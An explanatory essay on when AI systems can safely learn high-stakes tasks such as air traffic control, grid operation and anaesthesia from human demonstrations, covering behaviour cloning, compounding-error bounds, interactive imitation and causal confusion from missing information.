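# Which high-stakes tasks AI can learn safely from human demonstrations

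## What is a safe human demonstration?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone using it. Each record, called a demonstration, contains the situations a person faced during a task and the action they took in each. The person is the demonstrator, though occasionally another program fills this role, and the system that learns to act as the demonstrator would is the imitator. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes uses including acrobatic flight with model helicopters and tying surgical knots. Whether imitation learning suits work in which a mistake can kill depends on what a demonstration of the task contains and what it takes to make one.

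### How a system learns from records

A machine can start learning to drive by observing a human driver through a camera pointed at the road and a sensor on the steering wheel. Each record pairs an image of the road with the steering direction at that moment. Training on these records produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. If the machine learns only by predicting the recorded actions, with no further contact with the demonstrator or the task, researchers call this behaviour cloning.

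An early system of this kind was ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University at the end of the 1980s to steer a converted van. Pomerleau's paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the procedure. Software reduced each camera image to a 30 by 32 grid of brightness values and fed these 960 numbers into a small neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The network's thirty output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. For each image, the training program compared the network's output with the human's steering direction, then adjusted every connection slightly to reduce the difference. After about fifty rounds, or about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could follow the road at up to 20 miles per hour, including stretches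 it had never covered.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the objective in its simplest form. Take n recorded runs of the task with H decisions in each; H is called the horizon. For a candidate policy π, count the recorded decisions on which its action in situation x differs from the demonstrator's action a:

error(π) = (number of recorded decisions with π(x) ≠ a) / (n × H)

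Behaviour cloning selects the candidate policy whose actions differ least from the demonstrator's. If policies give probabilities, training instead raises the probability of the recorded actions. Neither method scores collisions or how the journey went, so a given difference in steering counts the same on an empty road as in front of a pedestrian.

### The early case for imitation

The original argument for copying people dates from when the main alternatives were to program a behaviour by hand or to let a machine find it by trial and error. Osa and colleagues note that experts can often show a task that they could not program. Although the first ALVINN network learned from computer-drawn roads labelled with the correct steering, Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN* that half an hour of training had produced a fairly successful road follower. His colleagues had taken many months to reach a similar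 level with hand-built image processing.

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a system to choose actions that earn a high score. Somebody has to write the scoring rule, which is surprisingly hard for good driving because the rule must set trade-offs such as how many seconds of delay are worth one harsh stop. Demonstrations show how to make these trade-offs without anyone having to specify them. The trials are also a problem, because a learner that starts from nothing will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried it or a similar one, as *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) pointed out.

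Both arguments are now somewhat weaker. Researchers can train a scoring rule on people's judgements instead of writing it themselves, and they can do much of the trial and error in a digital twin, a simulation of a real system that is built from operating data and checked against that data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of London's en route airspace that runs at up to 200 times real speed. Researchers still use imitation partly because of its results. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) includes tasks that systems learned from human demonstrations but that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison failed to learn.

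### Four ways to teach a learner

A driving instructor can drive while the pupil watches, or she can hand over the wheel and correct him as he drives. In the second method, called interactive imitation, the imitator acts and the demonstrator says what they would have done in the situations it reaches. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes a demonstration, which stands by itself, from a correction, which improves on an imperfect attempt. In robotics, according to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025), engineers usually train a policy on demonstrations first, then run it on the real machine while a teacher steps in when it errs. The corrections cover the learner's own mistakes, which no recording of the instructor would contain. But the learner has to actually make those mistakes, and the teacher has to know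 how to recover from a situation someone else created. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), which proposes one such method, lists among its limitations the assumption that the expert always knows the best correction and performs it accurately.

Alternatively, the pupil announces each manoeuvre ("I'm pulling out now") and waits for a yes. Saunders and colleagues tested this kind of approval on three video games. For four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any move that would have led to an outcome the experimenters had defined as catastrophic. A second program then learned to imitate the blocking and took over from the person. In the two games with simple catastrophes, the AI player went on to learn well without causing any. In the third, where the dangers were more varied, the rate of deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame and stayed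 there. The overseers didn't need to be good at the games, but they had to recognise danger in advance and supply a move that averted it. A mentor, by contrast, must be able to do the job, because a working system can ask the mentor for the right action before it acts.

Finally, an examiner who says nothing until the car has stopped gives an outcome judgement, which is a person's or an instrument's verdict on how a task turned out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves. However, the examiner's "fail" does not show which of several hundred decisions was at fault, so the learning system has to work that out. Reinforcement learning does this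 by making more attempts, while offline reinforcement learning uses only stored records. With both methods, the judgement comes too late to prevent a crash in the attempt being judged.

The four signals therefore require different things from people. A demonstrator must be able to do the task, but nobody is exposed to the learner while she does it. A driving examiner does not have to be able to drive, but someone has to ride with the learner before there is any driving to examine.

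### Three meanings of "safe"

A safe demonstration can mean that recording it puts nobody at extra risk, as when a driving instructor with a dashboard camera drives as she would have anyway. It can also mean that the recorded behaviour is safe, as when she keeps her distance and slows down near schools. Or it can mean that the system that learns from the recording will drive safely.

A demonstration can be safe to record even if the behavior it shows is dangerous, and the reverse is also possible. A camera in a habitual tailgater's car adds no risk, but it records dangerous driving. A stunt driver's recovery from a skid may be faultless, but staging the skid on a public road to record it would be reckless. Even good drivers make mistakes, and ALVINN's training procedure allowed for this. When new images replaced old ones in the training set, the procedure chose some of the old ones at random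 so that the driver's occasional steering mistakes would not accumulate.

A system trained on safe behaviour may not behave safely itself. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a dirt road with blurred edges and a distinct ditch along its right side. A person drove it without incident, and the network then drove it well in the same direction. Going the other way, the network swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined its internal connections and found only weak detectors for the road itself. Its steering depended mostly on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The network's error on the recorded pictures would not have revealed the problem, because the ditch did predict the steering in those pictures. *Physical AI* makes the general point that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use,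 which depends on whether the demonstrations include the situations the system later meets.

### Three jobs

An air traffic controller gives aircraft mandatory instructions on heading, height and speed to keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Radar positions arrive about every six seconds. Controllers who plan ahead use conflict-detection tools that typically cover the next 20 to 30 minutes, according to the *Final Project Report* of one development project. These tools identify possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do, so controllers still choose the instructions themselves, according to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

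A power grid operator keeps a transmission network within its limits by changing the output of power stations, switching lines in and out and, as a last resort, cutting off customers. Automatic relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. The operator makes decisions in the minutes afterwards, before other lines overheat, and in the hours before a fault, when there is time to prepare. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that the move away from fossil fuels is making this work more complex.

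An anaesthetist chooses and adjusts the drugs that keep a patient unconscious and free of pain, and manages the patient's breathing and blood pressure. The anaesthetist makes most adjustments over minutes, in response to the monitors. But if the airway closes, a few minutes without oxygen can injure the brain, and the anaesthetist has seconds to choose a response.

### Five conditions

How well a task suits learning from demonstrations depends on five conditions. Two of them are the demonstrator's competence, which affects whether the recorded behaviour is worth copying, and how the demonstrations are recorded, which affects who is put at risk to obtain them. The other three affect whether the AI's copy of the behaviour will be safe.

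1. Competent people already do the task. Theorists measure an imitator by the gap between its average result and the demonstrator's, and Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator can be anyone, not necessarily the best. By that measure a faithful copy of a bad driver is a success, so somebody has to establish competence separately. Air traffic control is well placed here. At NATS, which runs en route control in the United Kingdom, new trainees take a five-month basic course with about thirty simulator exercises, and instructors grade each one in six areas, safety and planning among them.

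2. People can record it without added danger. The cheapest source is the operator log, the routine record of what a control room or operating theatre measured and what its staff did. NATS holds such data on more than 20 million flights from 2016 onwards, as Pepper and colleagues report, and nobody flew differently for the sake of the archive. The condition fails when the wanted behaviour is a response to an emergency that somebody would have to bring about.

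3. The record holds what they knew and did. Suppose the instructor glances in her mirror, sees a van close behind and brakes gently where she would otherwise have braked hard. A forward-facing camera records gentle braking for no visible reason. An imitator that learns from such footage may brake gently with nothing behind it and a child in front. Records can also contain too much, as the ditch showed, since whatever happens to accompany the right action can take the place of the reason for it.

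4. Dangerous situations appear in it. This condition works against the previous ones, because competent people spend most of their effort staying out of danger. NATS trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, so a log of good controlling holds few moments at which separation is about to fail. ALVINN met the same problem on a small scale. The human kept to the middle of the road, and the network therefore never saw how to return to it. Pomerleau's remedy was to shift each picture sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and to calculate the steering that would bring the van back. Road geometry made that calculation easy. No comparable formula gives what an anaesthetist would have done had the patient's blood pressure been much lower. Near misses, events that could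 have caused harm but did not, through chance or because someone intervened, are one of the few natural sources of such moments.

5. Someone can correct the learner's mistakes in time. Small errors can carry an imitator into situations that its demonstrations never covered, where it errs again, so much depends on recoverability: how little is lost if one wrong action is taken and the demonstrator then takes over. Speed is part of it. Saunders and colleagues rule out human blocking for tasks that run too fast for a person to step in. They also separate catastrophes that a last-moment change of course can prevent from those already settled much earlier, like a lost point in table tennis when the bad move came hundreds of frames before. An instructor with her own brake pedal can stop a car that is drifting towards the kerb, but she can do very little once the pupil has begun to overtake on a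 blind bend. A controller's instruction that stays safe without a follow-up leaves a supervisor time to notice an error elsewhere. An anaesthetist can reverse some drugs with an antidote and must wait for others to wear off.

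## How far does a copy drift from the person it copied?

A behaviour-cloned imitator learns from the situations its demonstrator reached, but in use it faces the situations its own actions produce. Suppose an air traffic controller always turns aircraft well before they come near each other, and an imitator copies her almost perfectly. If it gives one turn a minute late, the two aircraft will be closer than any pair in her records, so the imitator will have no example of what she would do next. Its next instruction is then more likely to be wrong, and a wrong one moves the aircraft even further from the situations in her records. Researchers call this compounding error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the same action in what seems to be the same situation can have different results, so a strong wind could also start the drift, even if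 the imitator made no mistake.

### The standard bound

Theorists measure the damage as a loss, which is the demonstrator's average score on the task minus the imitator's. Let R be the most that one run of the task can score. The error is again the share of decisions in the demonstrator's runs on which the imitator would act differently. The standard ceiling on the loss, which Foster and colleagues restate, is

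loss ≤ R × H × error

In a run of H decisions, the chance of at least one departure from the demonstrator is at most H × error. Until the first departure, the imitator does exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it loses nothing. After that, the bound allows for the worst case, in which the imitator loses everything the run could have scored. If every decision can earn one point, R equals H and the bound becomes H² × error, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the loss. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that even a system with only three possible states can produce this rate of growth.

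Suppose a controller makes 200 decisions in a shift, each worth one unit, and an imitator departs from her on 0.1% of them. The chance that it departs at least once during the shift is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The expected loss is at most 200 × 200 × 0.001 = 40 units out of 200.

That is an upper bound. Even if each departure lost the full value of that decision and all later ones, the average loss would be about 19 units, because a departure late in the shift leaves few decisions to affect. In practice, many departures would do no harm, such as turning an aircraft left around another when the controller would have turned it right. These still count toward the error rate, just as the departures that matter do.

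### Teaching the imitator to recover

In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a form of interactive imitation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a procedure in which engineers run the current imitator, ask the demonstrator for the correct action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data, retrain and repeat. After some rounds the data include the late turn and how the controller would have responded to it.

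How much this helps depends on recoverability, which theorists express as a number, μ. It is the largest average loss from one wrong action when the demonstrator finishes the run:

μ = the maximum, over all situations x and actions a, of Q(x, demonstrator's action) − Q(x, a)

Here Q(x, a) is the average score from situation x onwards if someone takes action a and the demonstrator makes every later decision. μ can be anything from 0 to R. The bound for interactive imitation is then about

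loss ≤ μ × H × error in the imitator's own situations

because each wrong action costs at most μ, and a run contains H × error of them on average. If μ is 1 in the controller's shift, the bound is 1 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 units, compared with 40.

The comparison makes interactive imitation look slightly better than it is, because the two errors are different quantities. Engineers can estimate the error for behaviour cloning by testing the imitator on demonstrator records held back from training. To estimate the error for interactive imitation, they have to let the imitator act and then have the demonstrator judge the situations it got into. An imitator that is wrong 0.1% of the time in the controller's situations might be wrong half the time after a late turn. This is also why an easily recoverable task does not protect a behaviour-cloned policy, because μ describes what happens if the demonstrator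 takes over after a mistake, and the imitator has to carry on alone.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, theorists generally accepted H² as the price of learning from records alone. In 2024 Foster and colleagues showed that a different training objective avoids much of it. Instead of counting mismatched actions, they penalised the policy by log(1/p) for each recorded action, where p is the probability that the policy gave to that action. Adding up these penalties over a run amounts to asking how probable the policy makes the whole run. If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

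loss ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The horizon no longer appears, except that a longer task may have a larger R.

The proof tracks the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, rather than its error rate per decision. The two runs are identical until the first departure, so this chance is the same whether it is measured over the situations the demonstrator encounters or those the imitator encounters. A long run also contains more evidence than a short one. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, a bad tendency has more chances to show up when compared with the demonstrations. If it has separate parameters for each step, every step needs its own evidence, and the error bound again grows with H².

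An imitator that departs from the person on 0.1% of decisions still has an 18% chance of departing at least once in a 200-decision shift. But this result changes the error rate one should expect, because doubling the length of each recorded shift, while keeping the number of shifts the same, roughly halves the guaranteed limit on the error per decision.

The 2024 paper also proved that, under its assumptions, interactive imitation has no general advantage. Even with μ = 1, there are tasks on which every method, interactive or not, loses at least an amount proportional to H/n. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the loss did not grow as the runs got longer, but it grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings needed a more complex policy.

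However, the demonstrators in those experiments were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so a perfect copy was always among the candidates. This isn't guaranteed for a human controller, who may use information that the record leaves out. If no candidate can match the demonstrator, the remaining mismatch may again be multiplied by R × H. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, loss grew strongly with the horizon under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger. The paper suggests that candidates unable to represent the demonstrator may be a more fundamental cause of this growth than a shortage of data.

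When demonstrators vary their choices, as people do, the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many records. People also make slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what it takes to match the demonstrator as they would be without those slips, which is presumably what a hospital or an airline wants. If a demonstrator slips with probability η at each of a run's H decisions, learning from records alone can require a number of runs that grows like 1/(1 − η)^H. Intuitively, this is because only a fraction (1 − η)^H of the runs contain no slip.

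For 200 decisions, this factor is only about 1.2 at a slip rate of 0.1%, but roughly 30,000 at 5%. It becomes a problem when people slip about once per run or more. Interactive imitation reduces the growth to a polynomial in H, the number of decisions, although the result depends on the method. Sriraman and colleagues trained small language models to add 31 numbers, using a teacher with a 20% chance of error at each step. Learning from records failed completely, as did two standard interactive methods, but their own interactive method reached perfect accuracy.

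### Actions on a continuous scale

All the bounds so far count an action as either right or wrong. That suits an instruction such as "climb to 24,000 feet", but not a drug infusion that the anaesthetist set at 7.30 millilitres an hour and the imitator sets at 7.31. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner given n perfect examples of a smooth curve can get within about 1/n of the right value on average and still have no chance of matching it exactly. In that case, counting each action as right or wrong gives an error of 100% however much data the learner has, so the bounds guarantee nothing.

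The alternative is to measure how far the imitator's action is from the demonstrator's, but small distances can grow. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems so stable that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the demonstrator does. Even so, they constructed problems in which a smooth, simple imitator's error in operation is larger than its error on the demonstrator's situations by a factor that grows like 1.05^H, where H is the number of decisions, up to a ceiling. For 200 decisions that factor is about 17,000. The exponential growth matters more than the figure 1.05, which comes from their construction and not from any real machine.

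The construction uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator. The systems look identical in the demonstrations because neither demonstrator ever strays in one particular direction, but each demonstrator's way of steering would make the other system unstable. When an imitator that matches the demonstrations strays in that direction, any smooth response makes the deviation grow in at least one of the two systems. The imitator is like a driver who has never seen a skid and doesn't know whether steering left will straighten the car or spin it.

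In a simulation of this problem, the imitator's error on held-out records fell throughout training, but its performance when running the system got worse. Random control inputs eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless something consistently interferes with it.

There are several ways to avoid this problem. The imitator can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking. It can use a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, so that its randomness can vary with the situation. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations cover enough of the space around the demonstrator's usual path, and its loss then grows only in proportion to H. But if the system is unstable when left alone and the demonstrations stay close to that path, no method that uses only the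 demonstrator's data is safe in the worst case. The error can then double with every decision, even for policies that use the entire history of the run and for offline reinforcement learning.

### Why both results are true

The 2024 bound does not depend on the horizon because the imitator can learn to match the demonstrator's actions exactly and the policies it chooses from include a perfect copy. The exponential growth in the 2025 result requires actions on a continuous scale, records that leave out some directions of drift, and an imitator that has no information about how the system responds to control. With that information, the imitator could be restricted to policies that keep the system stable.

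One compromise is to round continuous actions to a fixed set of values. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that rounding adds a loss of at most about H² times the rounding error if the system is stable and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly from one situation to the next. This is much better than exponential growth. Evenly spaced values work well, but some rounding schemes learned from data produce tiny errors in the demonstrator's situations and still lose a fixed share of the score at every step in operation.

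By this standard, air traffic control is mostly discrete work. Controllers choose from a limited list of headings, levels and speeds, and an imitator can match "descend to 18,000 feet" exactly. The timing of an instruction is continuous, but a designer can treat each six-second radar update as a choice between speaking and waiting. This makes the horizon much longer, because the imitator then makes 600 decisions an hour, most of them to say nothing.

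Power grid operators make both discrete decisions, such as whether to open or close a line, and continuous ones, such as how much power a station should produce. In anaesthesia, choosing a drug and deciding whether to insert a breathing tube are discrete, but infusion rates and ventilator pressures are continuous, and responses to them vary between patients. The exponential results are therefore most worrying for anaesthesia, although a patient whose blood pressure returns to normal after a small change in dose is a stable system.

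### Remedies from robotics

Researchers have tested these remedies far more on robots than in hospitals or control rooms. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task. Policies that chose one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, compared with 89.2% for policies that acted in chunks.

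Surprisingly, policies that chose one action at a time from a slightly out-of-date observation did better still, at 94.0%. The researchers' explanation is that an older observation reflects fewer of the imitator's own mistakes, so it looks more like the demonstrator's records. Human habits also matter. A person opening a drawer pauses to make sure they have hold of the handle, and a policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long it has already been waiting.

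More data does not always solve the problem. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built a simulator whose scripted demonstrators move like people, with smooth, varied motions and occasional mistakes. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely even with unlimited fresh demonstrations, while policies that chose 25 actions at a time did well. Error on held-out records again predicted performance poorly, since performance often kept improving while that error rose.

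These remedies do not transfer easily to dangerous work. A robot that executes a chunk of 25 actions at the simulator's 50 actions per second acts for half a second without using new observations. An imitator that adjusted an anaesthetic infusion once a minute, in chunks of five adjustments, could go up to five minutes without responding to falling blood pressure. The mathematical guarantees are weak too. Lazzati and colleagues use a chunk or delay of k steps to reduce the worst-case growth from 2^H to about (k + 1)^(H/k), which is still a factor of 17 trillion for H = 200 decisions and k = 20. Robots evidently do much better than their worst case, but nobody can certify a machine on that basis.

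For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, recommend changing the demonstrations instead. They add random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the system carries them out, so the records show the demonstrator correcting small deviations in many directions. This avoids exponential growth in error without repeatedly questioning the demonstrator, and in one simulated running task it matched more elaborate interactive methods. On a real patient, it would mean deliberately disturbing the dose to see how the anaesthetist responds.

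### When one error is final

If a single wrong action can destroy the entire value of a run, and even the demonstrator could not recover from it, then μ equals R. The interactive bound becomes R × H × error, the same form as the bound for behaviour cloning, because learning to recover doesn't help when recovery is impossible. Interactive training also becomes dangerous outside a simulator, because the imitator's mistakes during training have real consequences. A system that asks a mentor before it acts avoids this danger, but it needs a mentor to be available.

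The bound therefore grows in proportion to the stakes of the task. Suppose a collision would lose as much as 10,000 ordinary shifts are worth. R rises from 200 to 2 million units, and the bound for an imitator with the same 0.1% error rises from 40 units to 400,000. To bring the bound back to 40, the error would have to fall to one wrong decision in ten million.

It will be hard to guarantee such a figure from records alone. With a million candidate policies and 99% confidence, the 2024 bound for deterministic demonstrators guarantees a loss of at most about 153/n of R, where n is the number of recorded shifts. Guaranteeing a loss below one ten-thousandth of R would therefore take about 1.5 million shifts, and a neural network has vastly more than a million candidate settings. A sharper proof might reduce the constant, but Foster and colleagues showed that in the worst case no method can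 make the loss shrink faster than 1/n.

μ is also a blunt measure, because it takes the maximum over every situation and every action. A job with one irreparable action among thousands of harmless ones has the same μ as a job in which every mistake is fatal. For a designer this is partly good news. If a separate safeguard reliably blocks the few irreparable actions, they no longer count towards the maximum, and the task that remains may have a μ low enough for an imitator to learn it from demonstrations and corrections.

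## What must the recording capture?

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that performance guarantees for imitation generally assume that the imitator receives the same information as the demonstrator. Recordings of people at work rarely meet this assumption. A driver hears horns, a controller notices hesitation in a pilot's voice, and an anaesthetist sees the colour of a patient's skin. If the recording leaves out such a cue, more recordings of the same kind won't help, because they all leave it out.

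### The horn that the camera missed

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a car that learns from camera recordings of human drivers, who can also hear. In a simplified version of the example, there are three positions where another car might be: in front, behind and to the side. Each has a one-half chance of being occupied. Horns sound when the number of these cars is odd, an unrealistic rule that keeps the arithmetic easy. The right response is to slow down if a horn sounds and carry on otherwise. The driver always does this and scores 1 every time.

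If the cameras cover all three places, the imitator can count the cars and work out whether a horn was sounding, so it also scores 1 despite the missing sound. Without the side camera, it can't work this out, because there is a 50% chance of a car at the side whatever it sees in front and behind. Slowing down is then right half the time, and every possible policy scores 0.5.

The copy can still match the driver's visible behaviour. For each combination of front and rear views, the recorded driver slows down half the time, and an imitator that tosses a coin reproduces this proportion exactly. An engineer would notice that the imitator predicts individual decisions badly, but a driver who simply varied her choices would be just as hard to predict. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a similar example using drone footage of motorways,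 which researchers really do use as data. Footage from overhead doesn't show the tail lights that drivers respond to. Here too, an exact copy of the recorded behaviour scores 0.5 and the driver scores 1.

Real robots can fail in the same way. In an experiment in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), operators used a two-armed robot to pick up a block with whichever arm was nearer. The operators could see the block, but the robot's cameras could not. After training on these demonstrations, the robot chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials. When the operators made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm, the robot trained on those demonstrations chose correctly every time. When the operators saw only the robot's view but already knew where the block was, the trained robot still chose correctly only 53% of the time.

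Limiting demonstrators to the information being recorded is practical in a robotics laboratory. But an anaesthetist who could use only what the monitors record would lack much of the information they need, so a hospital would have to record more instead. Interactive imitation does not necessarily make up for missing information. In the simulated tasks of *RAIL* (2026), behaviour cloning and the interactive method DAgger both failed when the demonstrator had information that the imitator lacked, but both matched or approached the demonstrator's performance when the two had the same information.

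### When copying can still work

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out when an imitator can do without some of the relevant information. Their test uses a diagram of the causes and effects in a decision, including causes that nobody recorded, with arrows running from each cause to its effects. They delete the arrows that lead out of the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome must come from something else, such as a shared cause. Imitation is possible if the imitator has a set of inputs that blocks all these connections. This means that once you know those inputs, you can learn nothing more from the demonstrator's choice about anything else that affects the outcome.

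The test fails without the side camera because the driver's decision to slow down is then a clue about the car at the side. The decision adds no information when the recording includes all the cameras. A missing cue is also harmless if it affects only the driver's choice. A driver might pick one of two equally safe lanes because she likes the view, and the recording doesn't need to capture that preference.

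If the test fails, there is at least one world that fits the diagram in which every imitator fails, though imitation may still work in the real world. When the action affects the outcome only through an intermediate result that the recording contains, the imitator may be able to reproduce that result without knowing what the demonstrator saw.

The test can also show that an imitator should ignore an available input. Zhang and colleagues simulated motorway driving in which the record showed whether the car on the left was braking. That car's driver responded to a tail light that the record did not show and to the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome. An imitator that ignored the neighbour's braking matched the demonstrator's pattern of outcomes to within 0.002, while one that used it was off by 0.29. Using the braking caused errors because, among cases where the neighbour brakes,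 the demonstrator's action is a clue to the weather. The action is a clue to whether the tail light is on, and if the neighbour brakes while the light is off, the weather is the likelier cause.

Most jobs consist of many decisions, so Kumor and colleagues extend the test by working backwards from the last decision, assuming at each one that the imitator will make all the later ones. A decision passes if the available inputs block the connections, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the imitator has made its later decisions. Suppose an anaesthetist chooses a first dose partly from how frail the patient looks, then adjusts it according to the recorded blood pressure. The imitator can get the first dose wrong and still match her results if the outcome depends only on the adjustments, but not if too large a first dose does lasting harm. Decisions that look safe to copy one at a time can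 also fail together, because a later choice may work only after an earlier one that the demonstrator based on something the recording doesn't show.

Someone has to draw the diagram, and they can't prove from a log that it is complete. Even with a correct diagram, errors can compound. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot in mazes, with a compass that the wind disturbed. Imitators that relied on the compass almost never reached the goal. Behaviour cloning without the compass achieved 89% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium maze and 71% in a large one, but only 31% when a humanoid robot needed more than a thousand steps. Two newer methods averaged about 90% across the tasks, but they also learn from their own trial runs, which makes them unsuitable if those runs endanger people.

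### What the demonstrator knew and what nobody knew

Statisticians call a hidden shared cause of this kind a confounder. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish between confounders that the expert can see and confounders that nobody can. Their example is airline pricing. Staff set profit margins knowing about holidays and events that the data leave out. Operating costs also move the final price, but the staff don't know the current costs when they set the margin. The recorded price is therefore

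recorded action = what the expert intended + a disturbance that nobody saw

The imitator should try to work out what the staff knew about holidays, without copying the cost changes as if someone had chosen them.

A history of past situations and actions can help with both. If prices have been unusually high all week, a holiday is probably under way, so recent history partly reveals what the expert knew. The disturbance needs older history. Suppose its influence disappears after k steps. Anything in the record from k or more steps ago is then unrelated to the current disturbance, and the training procedure can look for a policy that satisfies

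average of (recorded action − policy's action), given the history up to k steps ago = 0

The disturbance cancels out in this average, which leaves the part that the expert intended.

In a simulation of the pricing problem, a policy that used history but ignored the disturbance did about as badly as random choice. The method of Shao and colleagues came closest to the expert, but its advantage shrank as k grew. At k = 20, it did little better than a method that did not try to infer what the expert knew, because history that old contained few clues to current demand.

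The method also makes demanding assumptions. The disturbance must only add to the action, and it must fade within a known number of steps, a number that data generally cannot confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that the method does not suit every field, especially healthcare, where confounders typically act in more complicated ways. Their bound on the loss also includes a term proportional to δ × H², where δ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history does not reveal. Collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce that term.

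History can also mislead an imitator about its own actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a task with five levers, one of which is correct in each run. The demonstrator knows which one and usually pulls it, while the imitator gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. In the records, the last lever pulled is usually the right one, so the imitator learns to pull it again. But when the imitator acts on its own, its first pull is a guess. In some versions of the task, an imitator that learned only from records repeated its guess for 2,000 pulls and was right one time in five, because it treated its own action as evidence of what the demonstrator knew. Interactive imitation avoided this mistake whenever the feedback carried any information.

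### Signals that accompany an action

The levers and ALVINN's reliance on the ditch are examples of causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanies an action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the imitator brakes, so the imitator has no cue to start braking. An imitator that cannot see the dashboard has to use pedestrians ahead as its cue, and it drives well.

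de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, this reduced the imitator's error on held-out records but lowered its score in play. They also cite a driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. An imitator that received the car's past positions predicted held-out records better than one that did not, yet it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

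The problem is worst when actions change slowly. In an example from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), a policy that only repeats the previous action predicts all but one of a driver's actions, yet it would never start moving again after stopping. Similarly, if a controller speaks at 60 of the 600 radar updates in an hour, an imitator that never speaks matches her at 90% of the updates.

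One way to detect such copying is to keep the past the same and change something that should affect the action. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) uses real traffic data to build a test in which a car has the same first second of driving but several different destinations. To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues train policies on many combinations of inputs. They then either ask the expert about situations in which these policies disagree or run the policies and compare their scores, neither of which is possible with records alone.

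Researchers disagree about how much this affects current robots. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations often hurts performance, and its method keeps only a few key moments. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that long histories cause less trouble than earlier work suggested, given a suitable network design. Good results on ordinary tasks are only weak evidence of safety in dangerous work, because a misleading signal may match the right action in routine conditions and stop matching it in an emergency.

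### How bad was the alternative?

Even a complete record of inputs and actions does not show what would have happened if the person had acted differently. A driver avoiding a cliff may take the same path as one avoiding a muddy verge. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from demonstrations a scoring rule that makes the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. Many scoring rules usually fit, including some in which driving off the cliff is only slightly worse than driving into the mud.

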